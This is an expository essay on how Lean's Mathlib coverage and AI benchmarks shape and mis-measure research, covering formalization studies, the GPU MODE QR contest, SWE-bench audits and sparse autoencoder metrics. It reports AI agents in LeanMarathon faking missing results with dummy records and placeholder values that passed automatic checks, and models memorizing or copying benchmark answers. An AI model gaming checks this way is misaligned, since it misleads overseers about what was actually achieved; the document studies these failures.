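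The ten-hour example from earlier shows why automating checkable work might not free any time. In that example, doubling the value of checkable work moved the best split from 5 hours on each kind of work to 8 hours on checkable work and 2 on hard-to-check work. Now suppose that an hour spent directing agents produces as much checkable work as nine hours used to. Because value grows with the square root of output, nine times the output is worth three times as much, and the best split becomes 9 hours of directing agents and 1 hour of hard-to-check work. The researcher then spends more time on checkable work than before it was automated.

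The result changes if people want only a limited amount of checkable work. If what the researcher used to produce in 5 hours is enough, they can now get it from the agents with 33 minutes of direction, which leaves nearly nine and a half hours for everything else. The third view therefore depends on a usually unstated assumption that the demand for checkable work will level off.

There is little reason to expect demand for benchmarking to level off soon. Chen and colleagues say that benchmarks need new work as models become more capable and the tasks become too easy for them. AI companies also keep releasing new models, which each need testing. Demand might level off for a particular failure, since no model can do better than a perfect score.

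Spending more time on checkable work could still be right if the results are valuable enough. By Carlsmith's argument, experiments on how to evaluate AI research would be especially valuable, because they might later help with conceptual questions. A method that makes a model flatter its users less is useful, but it does much less to show whether people can trust an AI's philosophical arguments. So it matters which checkable problems the agents work on, as well as how many hours they save.

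A company that uses such agents could record how its alignment researchers divide their weeks before and after they get the agents, and compare teams that get them at different times. If the third view is right, the researchers should spend more hours on questions that have no score once they have the agents.

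## Do gaps in formal libraries steer mathematical research?

Lean can check a theorem only if somebody has already defined every term in it, much as Anthropic's agents needed benchmarks before they could start work. Mathlib has those definitions for some subjects but not others, so anyone who wants a machine-checked result, or help from an AI system that works in Lean, has a reason to prefer the subjects it covers well. Several groups have measured how uneven this coverage is, but finding out whether the unevenness affects what mathematicians study is much harder.

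### Why a missing definition stops a theorem

Suppose someone wants to state in Lean that the surface of a ball has positive curvature. If the library doesn't define curvature, Lean reports an error at that word, before checking any proof. The user then has to define curvature, and the usual definition relies on the Levi-Civita connection, a rule for comparing directions at neighbouring points. That rule relies on a way to measure lengths and angles on a curved space, which in turn requires a definition of a curved space.

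A missing theorem is less of an obstacle than a missing definition, because the user can assume the theorem and say so. The system in *Beyond the Library* did this with two earlier theorems when it formalized the unit-distance counterexample. But the user can't assume a fact about curvature until someone has defined curvature. If the user invents a function and calls it curvature, Lean may accept a theorem that has nothing to do with curved surfaces.

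### What Lean can state from a leading journal

In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in current research. The team, led by Kevin Buzzard, read all 207 papers that the Annals, a top pure mathematics journal, published from 2020 to mid-2026, excluding retractions and corrections. They rated how hard it would be to write each paper's main theorem in Lean. A rating of 1 means that Mathlib already contains every definition the statement needs, and 5 means that defining the terms would be a major research project.

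Only 40 papers got a 1, while 74, more than a third, got a 4 or a 5. Over ten months the team wrote 50 of the statements by hand. Of these, 36 came from papers rated 1 and none from papers rated 4 or 5. The results differ widely by field (a paper can count in more than one):

| Field | Papers | Stated in Lean | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 10 | 6 | 60% |
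| Number theory | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Group theory | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 | 15% |
| Differential geometry | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| Topological groups and Lie groups | 16 | 0 | 0% |

These shares partly reflect the team's choices. They began with the easiest statements, so a share of zero doesn't mean that no theorem in that field could be stated. They also wanted a wide range of fields, which may have led them to take on harder papers where coverage was thin. If so, the fields differ more than the table shows. Since they rated all 207 papers, each field's average rating would be a better measure than the share they stated.

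Some of the difficulty comes from how people write papers, and a bigger library wouldn't fix that. In partial differential equations, a "solution" may satisfy the equation at every point or only in an averaged sense. Authors often leave specialists to work out which they mean, and Browning and colleagues couldn't always tell from the paper.

Fields that look well covered also have gaps. Browning and colleagues say that it is often impossible at present to state theorems about Riemannian geometry (the study of curved spaces) and Lie theory (the study of continuous symmetries). They also list automorphic representations and Shimura varieties, which are central to much of modern number theory. So number theorists may be able to state all of their work in Lean or almost none of it, depending on their specialty.

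The table seems to contradict Quanta Magazine, which reported that Lean suits algebraic geometry better than graph theory, a part of combinatorics. Both can be right if Quanta Magazine meant how easy a field is to work with in Lean, rather than how easy its claims are to state. A graph is just a set of points with some pairs joined, so most claims about graphs need few definitions, but the proofs may depend on a picture or a long list of cases, which are tedious to write out. A theorem in algebraic geometry may need dozens of definitions, each built on the last, but people in the field already argue from general definitions and theorems, as Lean requires.

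Browning and colleagues similarly warn that the difficulty of a statement may have nothing to do with the difficulty of its proof. Several of their theorems about finite groups are stated in only elementary terms, but their proofs rely on the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof of the classification takes up more than ten thousand pages.

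AI is making proofs less of an obstacle. The team put the 50 statements on LeanEval, a public leaderboard, on 17 August 2026. By 2 October, people had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them, including all 11 that came from papers rated 2. Entrants could use as much computing power and human help as they liked, so this isn't a fair test of AI alone. But if a proof can follow a few weeks after a statement, missing definitions hold a field back more than they used to. The team didn't state the theorems from 127 papers rated 3 or more, and nobody can submit a Lean proof of those theorems until someone has worked out how to state them.

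### Thirteen results in numerical analysis

The Annals publishes pure mathematics, so it shows little about applied subjects such as numerical analysis, the study of how to compute approximate answers and how large the errors can get. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of Mathlib's roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas for results about the precision, stability or convergence of numerical methods. The search found 13, all in two files. One file contains an experimental model of computer arithmetic, and the other bounds the error of the trapezoidal rule, which estimates the area under a curve by cutting it into trapezoids.

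Mathlib has another 104 results on matrix algorithms, but they assume exact arithmetic. The QR algorithm, Venkatesh's example of something pure mathematicians missed, normally runs on computers that round their numbers, so a theorem about exact arithmetic can't show how accurate the algorithm's answers will be.

Two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Rocq, have a similar gap. Fountoulakis and colleagues found that 12 of 1,040 entries in Isabelle's main archive and 19 of 593 Rocq packages concern numerical methods. They read every hit from a keyword search, but may have missed results that use unusual words. Mathlib's total number of theorems is also uncertain, since Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) put it at 267,000 in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. With either total, fewer than one in 10,000 of Mathlib's theorems concern numerical analysis.

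Fountoulakis and colleagues also examined four benchmarks for testing AI systems in Lean. Of the 7,091 problems, one concerns a numerical method. It uses exact arithmetic to run three steps of gradient descent, which looks for a minimum by moving downhill. Most of the problems come from competitions and undergraduate mathematics, where rounding errors seldom come up, so the scarcity of numerical methods probably has more to do with the sources of the problems than with Mathlib.

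The survey supports the case for a Lean library of numerical analysis that its authors are building. They also use an audit of competition code to argue that people need one. That doesn't make the survey's low count wrong, but the reason for it remains unclear. Numerical analysts may have had little use for Lean.

### Coverage and pull

Mathlib's volunteers write about what they know and like, so the library would have gaps even if those gaps had never affected anyone's choice of topic. To show that the gaps influence which subjects people research, we need cases where someone passed over a problem they would otherwise have chosen. Such cases exist, but most concern which problems people give to AI systems.

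The clearest example is ArXivLean, a benchmark of statements from the abstracts of recent papers. Browning and colleagues report that its makers instructed the program that prepares the statements to exclude any that need definitions missing from Mathlib. The same rule would leave only 40 of the 207 Annals papers, or 19 percent. Such a benchmark measures how well a system handles mathematics that Mathlib already covers, so a company that works to raise its score may make its system better at those subjects than at others.

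Ju and colleagues built an AI agent called Archon that translates ordinary proofs into Lean. They first tried it on two of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research problems whose solutions weren't yet public. They say they chose the two for "Mathlib infrastructure support and mathematical significance". Even an important problem would therefore have been at a disadvantage if Mathlib covered its subject thinly.

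Archon later formalized an answer to an open problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. It wrote about 19,000 lines of Lean, including results from six earlier papers. Where the original argument used definitions that Mathlib lacked, Archon looked for a different proof that avoided them. The missing definitions affected the proof but not the choice of theorem. Such changes can be improvements, as Johan Commelin's simpler object was in the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

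Gaps can also affect which formulation researchers choose. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) formalized in Lean the construction of a simple quantum field theory whose particles don't interact. Physicists have several mathematically different ways to set this up. Douglas and colleagues say that the definitions and theorems already in Lean's libraries strongly influenced which one they chose, and that the result is sometimes less conventional for a physicist. People who fear that Mathlib will make everyone use the same definitions could cite this paper. But the team chose the subject because it was foundational and simple enough to show whether such work was practical, and they formalized it despite the gaps.

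Nobody appears to have shown that mathematicians have left or taken up a subject because of what Mathlib contains. The nearest thing to direct evidence is that de Dios Pont and colleagues, who worked on phase retrieval, preferred problems that were easy to state in Lean, though they mostly chose among problems in their own area.

Combinatorics has the largest share of stated theorems in the table, and it is the field whose share of preprints grew in Nee and colleagues' figures. A pull from Mathlib might explain this correlation, but so might other tools, because people can attack many combinatorial problems with a computer search or a language model without using Lean.

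The number of papers about formalization is also rather small. Fountoulakis and colleagues counted about 160 preprints from September 2026 whose title or abstract mentions formalizing mathematics, up from about 15 a month in early 2024. Even if all 160 were mathematics papers, they would be about 3.5 percent of the roughly 4,500 new preprints that mathematicians posted each month in the first eight months of 2026. Combinatorics alone grew by about 200 papers a month. Formalization could directly account for most of that growth only if nearly all of the 160 were about combinatorics, and many are about AI systems or other fields. Some authors use Lean without mentioning it in the abstract, and others may use AI that is good at combinatorics because its makers trained it on Lean problems. These counts don't measure either kind of influence.

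### When AI systems meet a gap

In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that uses a team of AI agents to formalize whole research papers. They gave it OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture mentions only points and distances, but the disproof uses deep results about number systems that Mathlib mostly lacked. The system's rules also forbade the agents to assume those results. The agents faked them by representing a number system with a dummy record and filling in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted the code and it passed the project's automatic checks, but it proved nothing about actual number systems. The run stalled because later steps needed properties that the dummy didn't have.

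This shows that a gap can make a system fail even when the theorem is easy to state. But the system in *Beyond the Library* and Boris Alexeev, working with ChatGPT, both formalized the theorem, so this doesn't show that the gap kept the result out of Lean.

LeanMarathon itself did better with a smaller gap. When it formalized the proof of Erdős Problem 1196, one step depended on the fact that a certain function always increases. The paper deals with this in a single sentence, but Mathlib contained neither the fact nor the probability theory behind it. Over five rounds, the agents traced the missing pieces back to something they could prove, then built up from there. The whole run cost about $189 in language-model time.

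*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. Arnal and colleagues chose theorems that went beyond what Mathlib covers directly but were close enough to its foundations for an AI system to build the rest. With a limit of $200 per theorem, GPT-6 Astra proved 281, and 73 percent of its accepted solutions introduced new definitions. The researchers found little difference between fields. The amount the systems had to build mattered more. The longer Astra's solution to a problem, the fewer of the nine tested models could solve it.

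For these theorems, a gap in the library meant extra work that a good enough system could usually do. But human experts had already written the definitions needed to state each theorem, and the systems only had to add what the proofs required. So the test doesn't show that AI can state theorems in a field where the basic definitions are missing. The finding that field hardly matters may also reflect the choice of problems, since Arnal and colleagues left out anything too far from Mathlib.

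### AI-built libraries and two very large proofs

Douglas and colleagues estimate that Mathlib grows by about 300,000 lines a year, which they equate to one textbook every two months. At that rate, they say, it would take many years to cover the background needed for research in differential geometry, partial differential equations and Lie groups, the fields at the bottom of the table. AI could speed this up a great deal, but how much it helps these fields depends on what people ask it to write.

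The most direct attempt to fill the gaps is Tau Ceti, a library in which AI agents write and review all the mathematics and people write the plans. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, runs it as one of three AI projects. It aims to formalize as much mathematics as possible, especially what graduate students in each subject would know, and leaves recent research results to others. Its description mentions Sobolev spaces, which are basic to the modern theory of partial differential equations, and differential geometry as subjects too important to wait for a student who wants to formalize them first. The project is therefore at least intended to reach thinly covered fields.

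Other projects have begun to use Tau Ceti. The *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists nine packages that depend on it. Browning and colleagues suggest using its definitions to state more theorems from the Annals, though they say somebody would have to review each one carefully. Tau Ceti's makers don't expect people to trust AI-written definitions at first either, but they hope trust will grow as the agents prove more theorems with them and connect them to the rest of mathematics.

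AI review can catch mistakes that people miss. AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements that Browning and colleagues had already checked by hand. But those audits compared each statement with a paper that people had written, and people then judged the findings. When AI both writes and reviews a definition, the writer and reviewer may share a misunderstanding, as de Dios Pont and colleagues' five agents did.

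Fountoulakis and colleagues also report two announcements that make Mathlib's usual pace look very slow. Anthropic said that it had produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with little human involvement. The theorem says that

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom announced a complete formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, with about 43.1 million lines of Lean. It took 24 days, used AI agents that mathematicians and engineers directed, and built on earlier formalizations. Mathlib would need more than 140 years to add that many lines at the rate Douglas and colleagues give. Both reports come from the companies themselves, and a count of lines says nothing about how much of the code other people can use.

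These projects mostly deepen subjects that Lean could already express. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers and powers. The classification takes much more to state, because someone has to define several families of groups and 26 exceptions, but those definitions belong to group theory, one of the better-covered fields in the table. The classification gives group theorists a result they often rely on, including in several of the Annals papers, but it doesn't help define concepts from other fields, such as curvature. Formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem may expand coverage more than the statement suggests, because the known proof uses elliptic curves and modular forms and needs many definitions that don't appear in the statement. Other number theorists would benefit if those definitions were general enough to reuse.

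Smaller AI projects show the same tendency. A group of Claude agents maintains AINTLIB, a library of number theory. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read existing Mathlib files and suggest small facts that they lack. The project has produced 1,506 checked proofs, and Mathlib's maintainers have accepted a few. This work is useful because missing facts of this kind cause a lot of frustration. But because the method starts from existing files, it can do little for subjects that have no files in Mathlib.

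Some of the work on thin fields still comes mainly from people. The University of Bonn's *mathlib contributions* describes a project of about 7,000 lines on the Levi-Civita connection, the rule from the curvature example. Mathlib has accepted about 3,000 of those lines, and most of the rest await review. Fountoulakis and colleagues' library already includes selected material from all 28 chapters of a standard book on numerical accuracy. These examples suggest that AI has so far mainly deepened coverage of fields already in the libraries, while people have made some of the clearest efforts to build up thin ones. Tau Ceti could change that quickly if its agents carry out plans in geometry and analysis.

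Repeating the Annals ratings every year would show whether the libraries are filling their gaps. Reviewers could rate the same 207 papers twice, once with Mathlib alone and once with Tau Ceti added. If papers on partial differential equations and Lie groups moved from a 4 or 5 to a 1 or 2, the libraries would be expanding into fields they had barely covered. If the ratings hardly changed while the libraries kept growing, most of the new material would be in fields they already covered.

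To measure whether libraries draw mathematicians toward certain subjects, researchers would have to track both. They could record when a library first includes a subject's basic definitions, then check whether more people move into that subject than into similar ones that still lack definitions. The movement should be strongest among people who already use Lean. Even then, the subject might have been added because interest in it was already growing. Tau Ceti's public plans could help separate these two explanations, because they show when people asked for a subject as well as when the agents supplied it.

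## Do benchmark scores keep tracking what they stand for?

AI researchers depend on benchmarks much as Lean users depend on Mathlib. AI researchers can easily compare their work with other people's only on tasks that somebody has already turned into a scored test. The score is a proxy for something else, such as programming skill. It may stop tracking that skill, and it may also draw researchers toward tasks that have scores. The evidence that scores stop tracking skills is much stronger than the evidence that they redirect research.

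### Luck, extremes, causes and gaming

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

The mildest comes from luck. Suppose that

score = quality + error,

where quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean zero and the same variance. Nothing then distinguishes the two parts of a score, so an entry that scores 4 owes, on average, 2 points to quality and 2 to error. In general, the expected quality is

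score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, the entry's expected quality is 3.2. The highest scorer is still the best choice, but people should expect its quality to be lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart failure to correct, because anyone who knows the two variances can do it.

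Errors can do more damage if a few of them are huge. Suppose scores normally equal quality exactly, but one entry in a thousand uses a trick that adds 10 points. An entry that scores 3 is excellent, but one that scores 10 is almost certainly an average entry with the trick, so choosing the highest score is worse than choosing a fairly high one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether pushing a measure too far is useless or harmful depends on how common such large errors are.

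A measure can also fail at extremes that nobody has tested. Wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule that fits measurements near the ground can be badly wrong higher up. More measurements near the ground wouldn't reveal the problem.

Sometimes the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model trained to write good answers. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a scoring program may learn to reward length, and the model will then write longer answers that are no better. Similarly, the heart drugs steadied the heartbeat without making patients healthier.

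Finally, people may game the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that these failures often occur together, and a recent programming competition seems to have involved more than one of them.

### The fastest matrix code

In the summer of 2026 GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write code for graphics chips, held four competitions in matrix computation. One asked for fast code to compute the QR factorization from Venkatesh's example, which splits a matrix A into Q and R. Computers round their numbers, so the organizers allowed small errors. For a matrix with n rows and n columns, they required

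size of (R − QᵀA) ≤ 20nε × size of A,

where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped and ε, about 0.0000001, is the precision of the arithmetic. They set a similar limit on how far the columns of Q could be from perpendicular.

Each entry had to pass 22 test cases and then 12 more, which were also used to measure its speed. The winner ran in 1.22 milliseconds, 107 times faster than the baseline, a standard routine from the chip maker NVIDIA.

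Fountoulakis and colleagues then ran the five fastest entries on 1,050 more cases from the organizers' own generator and used the organizers' checker to judge the results.

| Entry | Failures in 12 scored cases | Failures in 1,050 new cases | Matrix types with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0 | 155 | 9 of 10 |
| Second | 0 | 46 | 2 of 10 |
| Third | 0 | 327 | 9 of 10 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | 1 of 10 |
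| Fifth | 0 | 357 | 10 of 10 |
| NVIDIA baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

On some matrices the winner's output contained values that weren't even finite numbers.

Luck probably explains only a little of this. If the 12 scored cases had been a random sample of the new ones, an entry that fails 34 percent of the time, as the fifth did, would have passed them all with probability

0.66¹² ≈ 0.007.

But the organizers always scored the same 12 kinds of case, and competitors could try as often as they liked. The programmer in fifth place, who was new to QR, described running nearly 2,000 experiments with AI coding agents in fifteen days. That many attempts can fit a program to the test even if nobody intends it.

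Some of the fitting is visible in the code. Four of the five entries check whether the input looks like one of the generator's special constructions and, if so, run separate code for it. One of them inspects four matrices in a batch and, if they match a certain pattern, processes only 768 of the 1,024 columns of every matrix in the batch. This saves time but is safe only if the rest of the batch has the same pattern.

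The exact counts are less certain than the general result. Fountoulakis and colleagues didn't rerun the QR failures. They did rerun some failures in another competition, where one entry failed on 85 inputs but then passed all fifteen reruns, and nobody knows why. But leading entries failed on new inputs in all four competitions. All twenty had passed their scored cases, and eighteen failed on the new inputs.

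This problem is easy to fix by testing entries on new matrices, because a generator can produce as many as anyone wants. Even the fourth entry, which failed about once in 350 cases, would have had a 94 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 random ones. The organizers could have run such a test before announcing a winner. Renewing a benchmark is much harder when people have to find and prepare every problem.

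### Two tests of programming

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects. An AI system reads the description of a bug and tries to fix the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three software engineers checked each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024, yet many faults remained.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit covered only problems that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the rate of serious faults it found, 59.4 percent (82 problems), doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Those 82 are 16.4 percent of all 500 problems, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may include more faulty ones.

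The tests in 49 of the faulty problems were too strict. One problem required a function named "get_annotation", although its description never mentioned that name. The tests in another 26 checked for things the description didn't ask for. One of these problems came from a software update that fixed three bugs, but the AI system saw a description of only one.

A good programmer who had never seen the official fix would usually fail such tests, yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which mention an option the tests required. OpenAI also got models from three companies, itself included, to reproduce official fixes from memory.

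If none of the 82 faulty problems can be solved without such knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent. Faulty problems matter little when every model scores far below that ceiling, because they lower all scores by about the same amount. Close to the ceiling, a model that has memorized a few more fixes can outscore a model that programs better.

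The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic reason to abandon the test, since leaked answers can make its rivals look better. That is possible, but anyone can verify the faults in the published problems.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set. Engineers reviewing the same tasks judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the set. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of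 the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

This estimate covers the whole public set, unlike the 59.4 percent from the earlier audit, though it may be too low if the filter missed faulty tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. That category is narrower than broken tasks, which also include some that are too easy to pass.

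If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete fixes, and the engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' edit histories.

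### Ideas that score badly at first

A bad test can still be meant to measure an important skill. The GPU competition and the SWE-bench audits show scores diverging from quality, but they don't show that anyone neglected a better question to chase those scores.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument that benchmarks do cause such neglect, in *Position*. They borrow the biological term "exaptation", which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became important for another. For example, some jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also become valuable for unexpected reasons, but only if people keep working on them long enough. A benchmark rewards what works on today's tasks. If publication, money and jobs all depend on benchmark scores, researchers may abandon an idea whose value would take twenty years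 to appear.

New ideas also start at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years tuning the leading method and writing software for it, and anyone with a different approach has to redo much of this work to get a comparable score. The first neural systems for machine translation appeared by 1997, but statistical systems led the field until about 2014, when neural systems had enough data and computing power to compete. In the late 1990s, many researchers likewise left neural networks for support vector machines, which were another method for classifying data and did better on the benchmarks of the time.

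These cases show that good ideas can stay out of favour for a long time, but not that benchmarks were the main cause. Neural translation needed computers that didn't exist in 1997, so benchmark scores may have accurately reflected which method worked better then. More funding might have produced better neural systems sooner, or just fifteen years of disappointing results.

All the ideas in these examples also succeeded in the end, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the ones that were abandoned. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. That is a reasonable argument for funding some unfashionable work, but it doesn't show how much to spend, because most ideas that score badly are bad.

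Lotfi and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues, which found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing and that researchers were specializing more in methods that need a lot of computing power. Lotfi and colleagues accept that company funding, the cost of computing and the success of those methods also contributed, so this trend is weak evidence about the effect of benchmarks in particular. Another study they cite examined sixty benchmarks for language models and found that models now routinely reach the top of the scale. When that happens, researchers usually build a harder benchmark instead of asking whether they should judge the work differently. OpenAI's move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro fits this pattern. The research organization CAIS made the same move on its public dashboard, as *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

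Researchers could use the move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro to test whether benchmarks steer research. Verified contains only Python problems, while Pro adds Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. If developers follow the benchmark, their systems should have improved faster in those three languages after the switch than in languages that neither benchmark covers. Researchers would need to measure this with fresh problems and account for the possibility that Pro's makers picked languages that were already attracting attention.

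### What shared tests made possible

The statistician David Donoho has argued that shared data, shared code and open competition speed up research through what he calls "frictionless reproducibility". If somebody claims to have a better method, other people can run it on the same data the same day and, if it works, build on it. Progress accumulates because nobody has to repeat the earlier work or trust the person who did it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) therefore go too far when they say, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, that chasing top scores has no engineering, scientific or societal justification and continues because it brings money and reputation.

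The history of AI supports him. Before the late 1980s, researchers had several rival theories of intelligence and no agreed way to compare them. Lotfi and colleagues, who criticize benchmarks, say this contributed to repeated cycles of excitement and disappointment. American government funders, especially the defence research agency DARPA, then began to organize research around shared data and automatic scoring. Returning to judgment by argument alone might protect unusual ideas, but it would make it harder to find out which of them work.

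Benchmarks can even help an unfashionable idea. In 2012 a neural network won decisively on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, and researchers who had given up on neural networks came back to them. But a benchmark can help an idea only once it works well enough to win, so ImageNet did not help the people who kept working on neural networks in the years before.

Recht, who wrote a commentary on Donoho's paper, describes machine learning as a search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the others. His description and Donoho's can both be right, because shared scores speed up work on measurable goals and do nothing for the rest. The speed is worth having when people agree on the goal, have compared the score with success in real use, and can replace the test before models reach its ceiling or learn its answers. Object recognition in photographs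 met these conditions fairly well for years. The critics have a stronger case when a method can't yet compete, or when people still disagree about what counts as success.

Safety research often falls into the second group. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of social bias. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, and can count the ones it still makes. The model may still describe members of different groups in subtly different ways, which is harder to measure and so easier to neglect. The paper also cites a study by Ren and colleagues, who found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general ability. A team could raise its score on one of these by making its model more capable but no safer.

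Lotfi and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental for words such as "aligned", "safe" and "interpretable", because people have to decide what these words mean before measuring anything. For fairness, researchers have proved that several plausible definitions usually can't all hold at once. Whoever builds a benchmark has to choose one, and a team that improves its score may be making its system less fair by another definition. More accurate scoring wouldn't solve this, because the disagreement is about what to score.

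## Sparse autoencoders: scores against usefulness

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Since 2023, much of this research has concerned the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity in terms people may be able to understand. A computer can score an SAE quickly, and researchers designed a series of new versions to score better. In 2025, several groups tested whether SAEs helped with practical tasks and found that simpler methods usually worked better.

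### How an SAE splits up a model's activations

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that researchers often use for this work, produces 2,304 of them per layer. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model keeps track of many more features than it has numbers, such as languages, professions or the Golden Gate Bridge, and gives each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The directions overlap, but this does little harm if only a few features are active at a time. The activations x are then roughly

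x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …,

where each f is the direction of a feature, each a is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero.

An SAE tries to recover the directions from many examples of x, without any labels. It first calculates a much longer list of strengths,

h = ReLU(Wx + b),

where training sets the numbers in W and b, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. It then multiplies each strength by a direction, which it also learns in training, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. In the basic version, training minimizes

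‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second term is a penalty, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the strengths and λ sets how heavily it counts. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every word, which would be no easier to read than the original activations. Training on the penalty alone would make every strength zero.

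Suppose x is (3, 4), the SAE returns (2.9, 3.8) using two features with strengths 2 and 3, and λ is 0.01. The loss is

0.1² + 0.2² + 0.01 × (2 + 3) = 0.10.

An SAE that reconstructed x perfectly but used strengths adding up to 12 would have a loss of 0.12, so training would lead to the first one instead.

This loss does not measure meaning. Researchers hope that an SAE that describes activations with few features will find the ones the model uses, but they have no list of those features to compare with. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how the loss can even reward the wrong features. Every pig is a mammal, so the word "pig" should activate one feature for pigs and another for mammals. If both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the penalty is 2λ. The SAE can instead combine both directions in the pig feature, which then needs a strength of only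 √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as good, but the mammal feature now represents "mammals except pigs". Because of this problem, called feature absorption, a feature for words that start with S might work on 95 percent of them and fail on the rest for no obvious reason.

### The usual scores

Researchers usually report how many features are active on average, often between 20 and 200, along with the reconstruction error. They also measure how well the language model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x. A language model's own loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The score, loss recovered, is

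(loss with SAE − loss with layer removed) / (intact loss − loss with layer removed).

Take a model whose loss is 3.0 when intact, 10.0 with the layer removed and 3.35 with the SAE in place. The SAE recovers

(3.35 − 10.0) / (3.0 − 10.0) = 0.95,

or 95 percent. That sounds like a nearly perfect copy, but the extra 0.35 can be a large loss of ability. It means that the model typically gives the right word 30 percent less probability than before, since e^(−0.35) is about 0.70. Suppose, as an illustration, that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power that went into training. Getting from 3.35 down to 3.0 would then take about nine times as much computing power. The score is high mainly because removing a layer does so much damage. If the loss without the layer had been 4.0, the same SAE would have recovered only 65 percent.

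Automated interpretability measures how easy features are to describe. One language model looks at texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "math expressions". Another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the score shows how often it is right. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early SAE paper, already used such scores. But an average over all features can mislead. An SAE would score very well if it had thousands of features that each respond to one pair of words, plus a few incomprehensible ones that are always active and do most of the reconstruction.

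According to Karvonen and colleagues, most new designs aimed to reconstruct activations better with the same number of active features. For example, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) presented its design as a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it did better on one of these measures without doing worse on the other. Taken to the limit, this aim makes no sense, because an SAE with a separate feature for every possible activation would reconstruct each one perfectly with only one active feature, but would explain nothing.

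### Good scores from random networks

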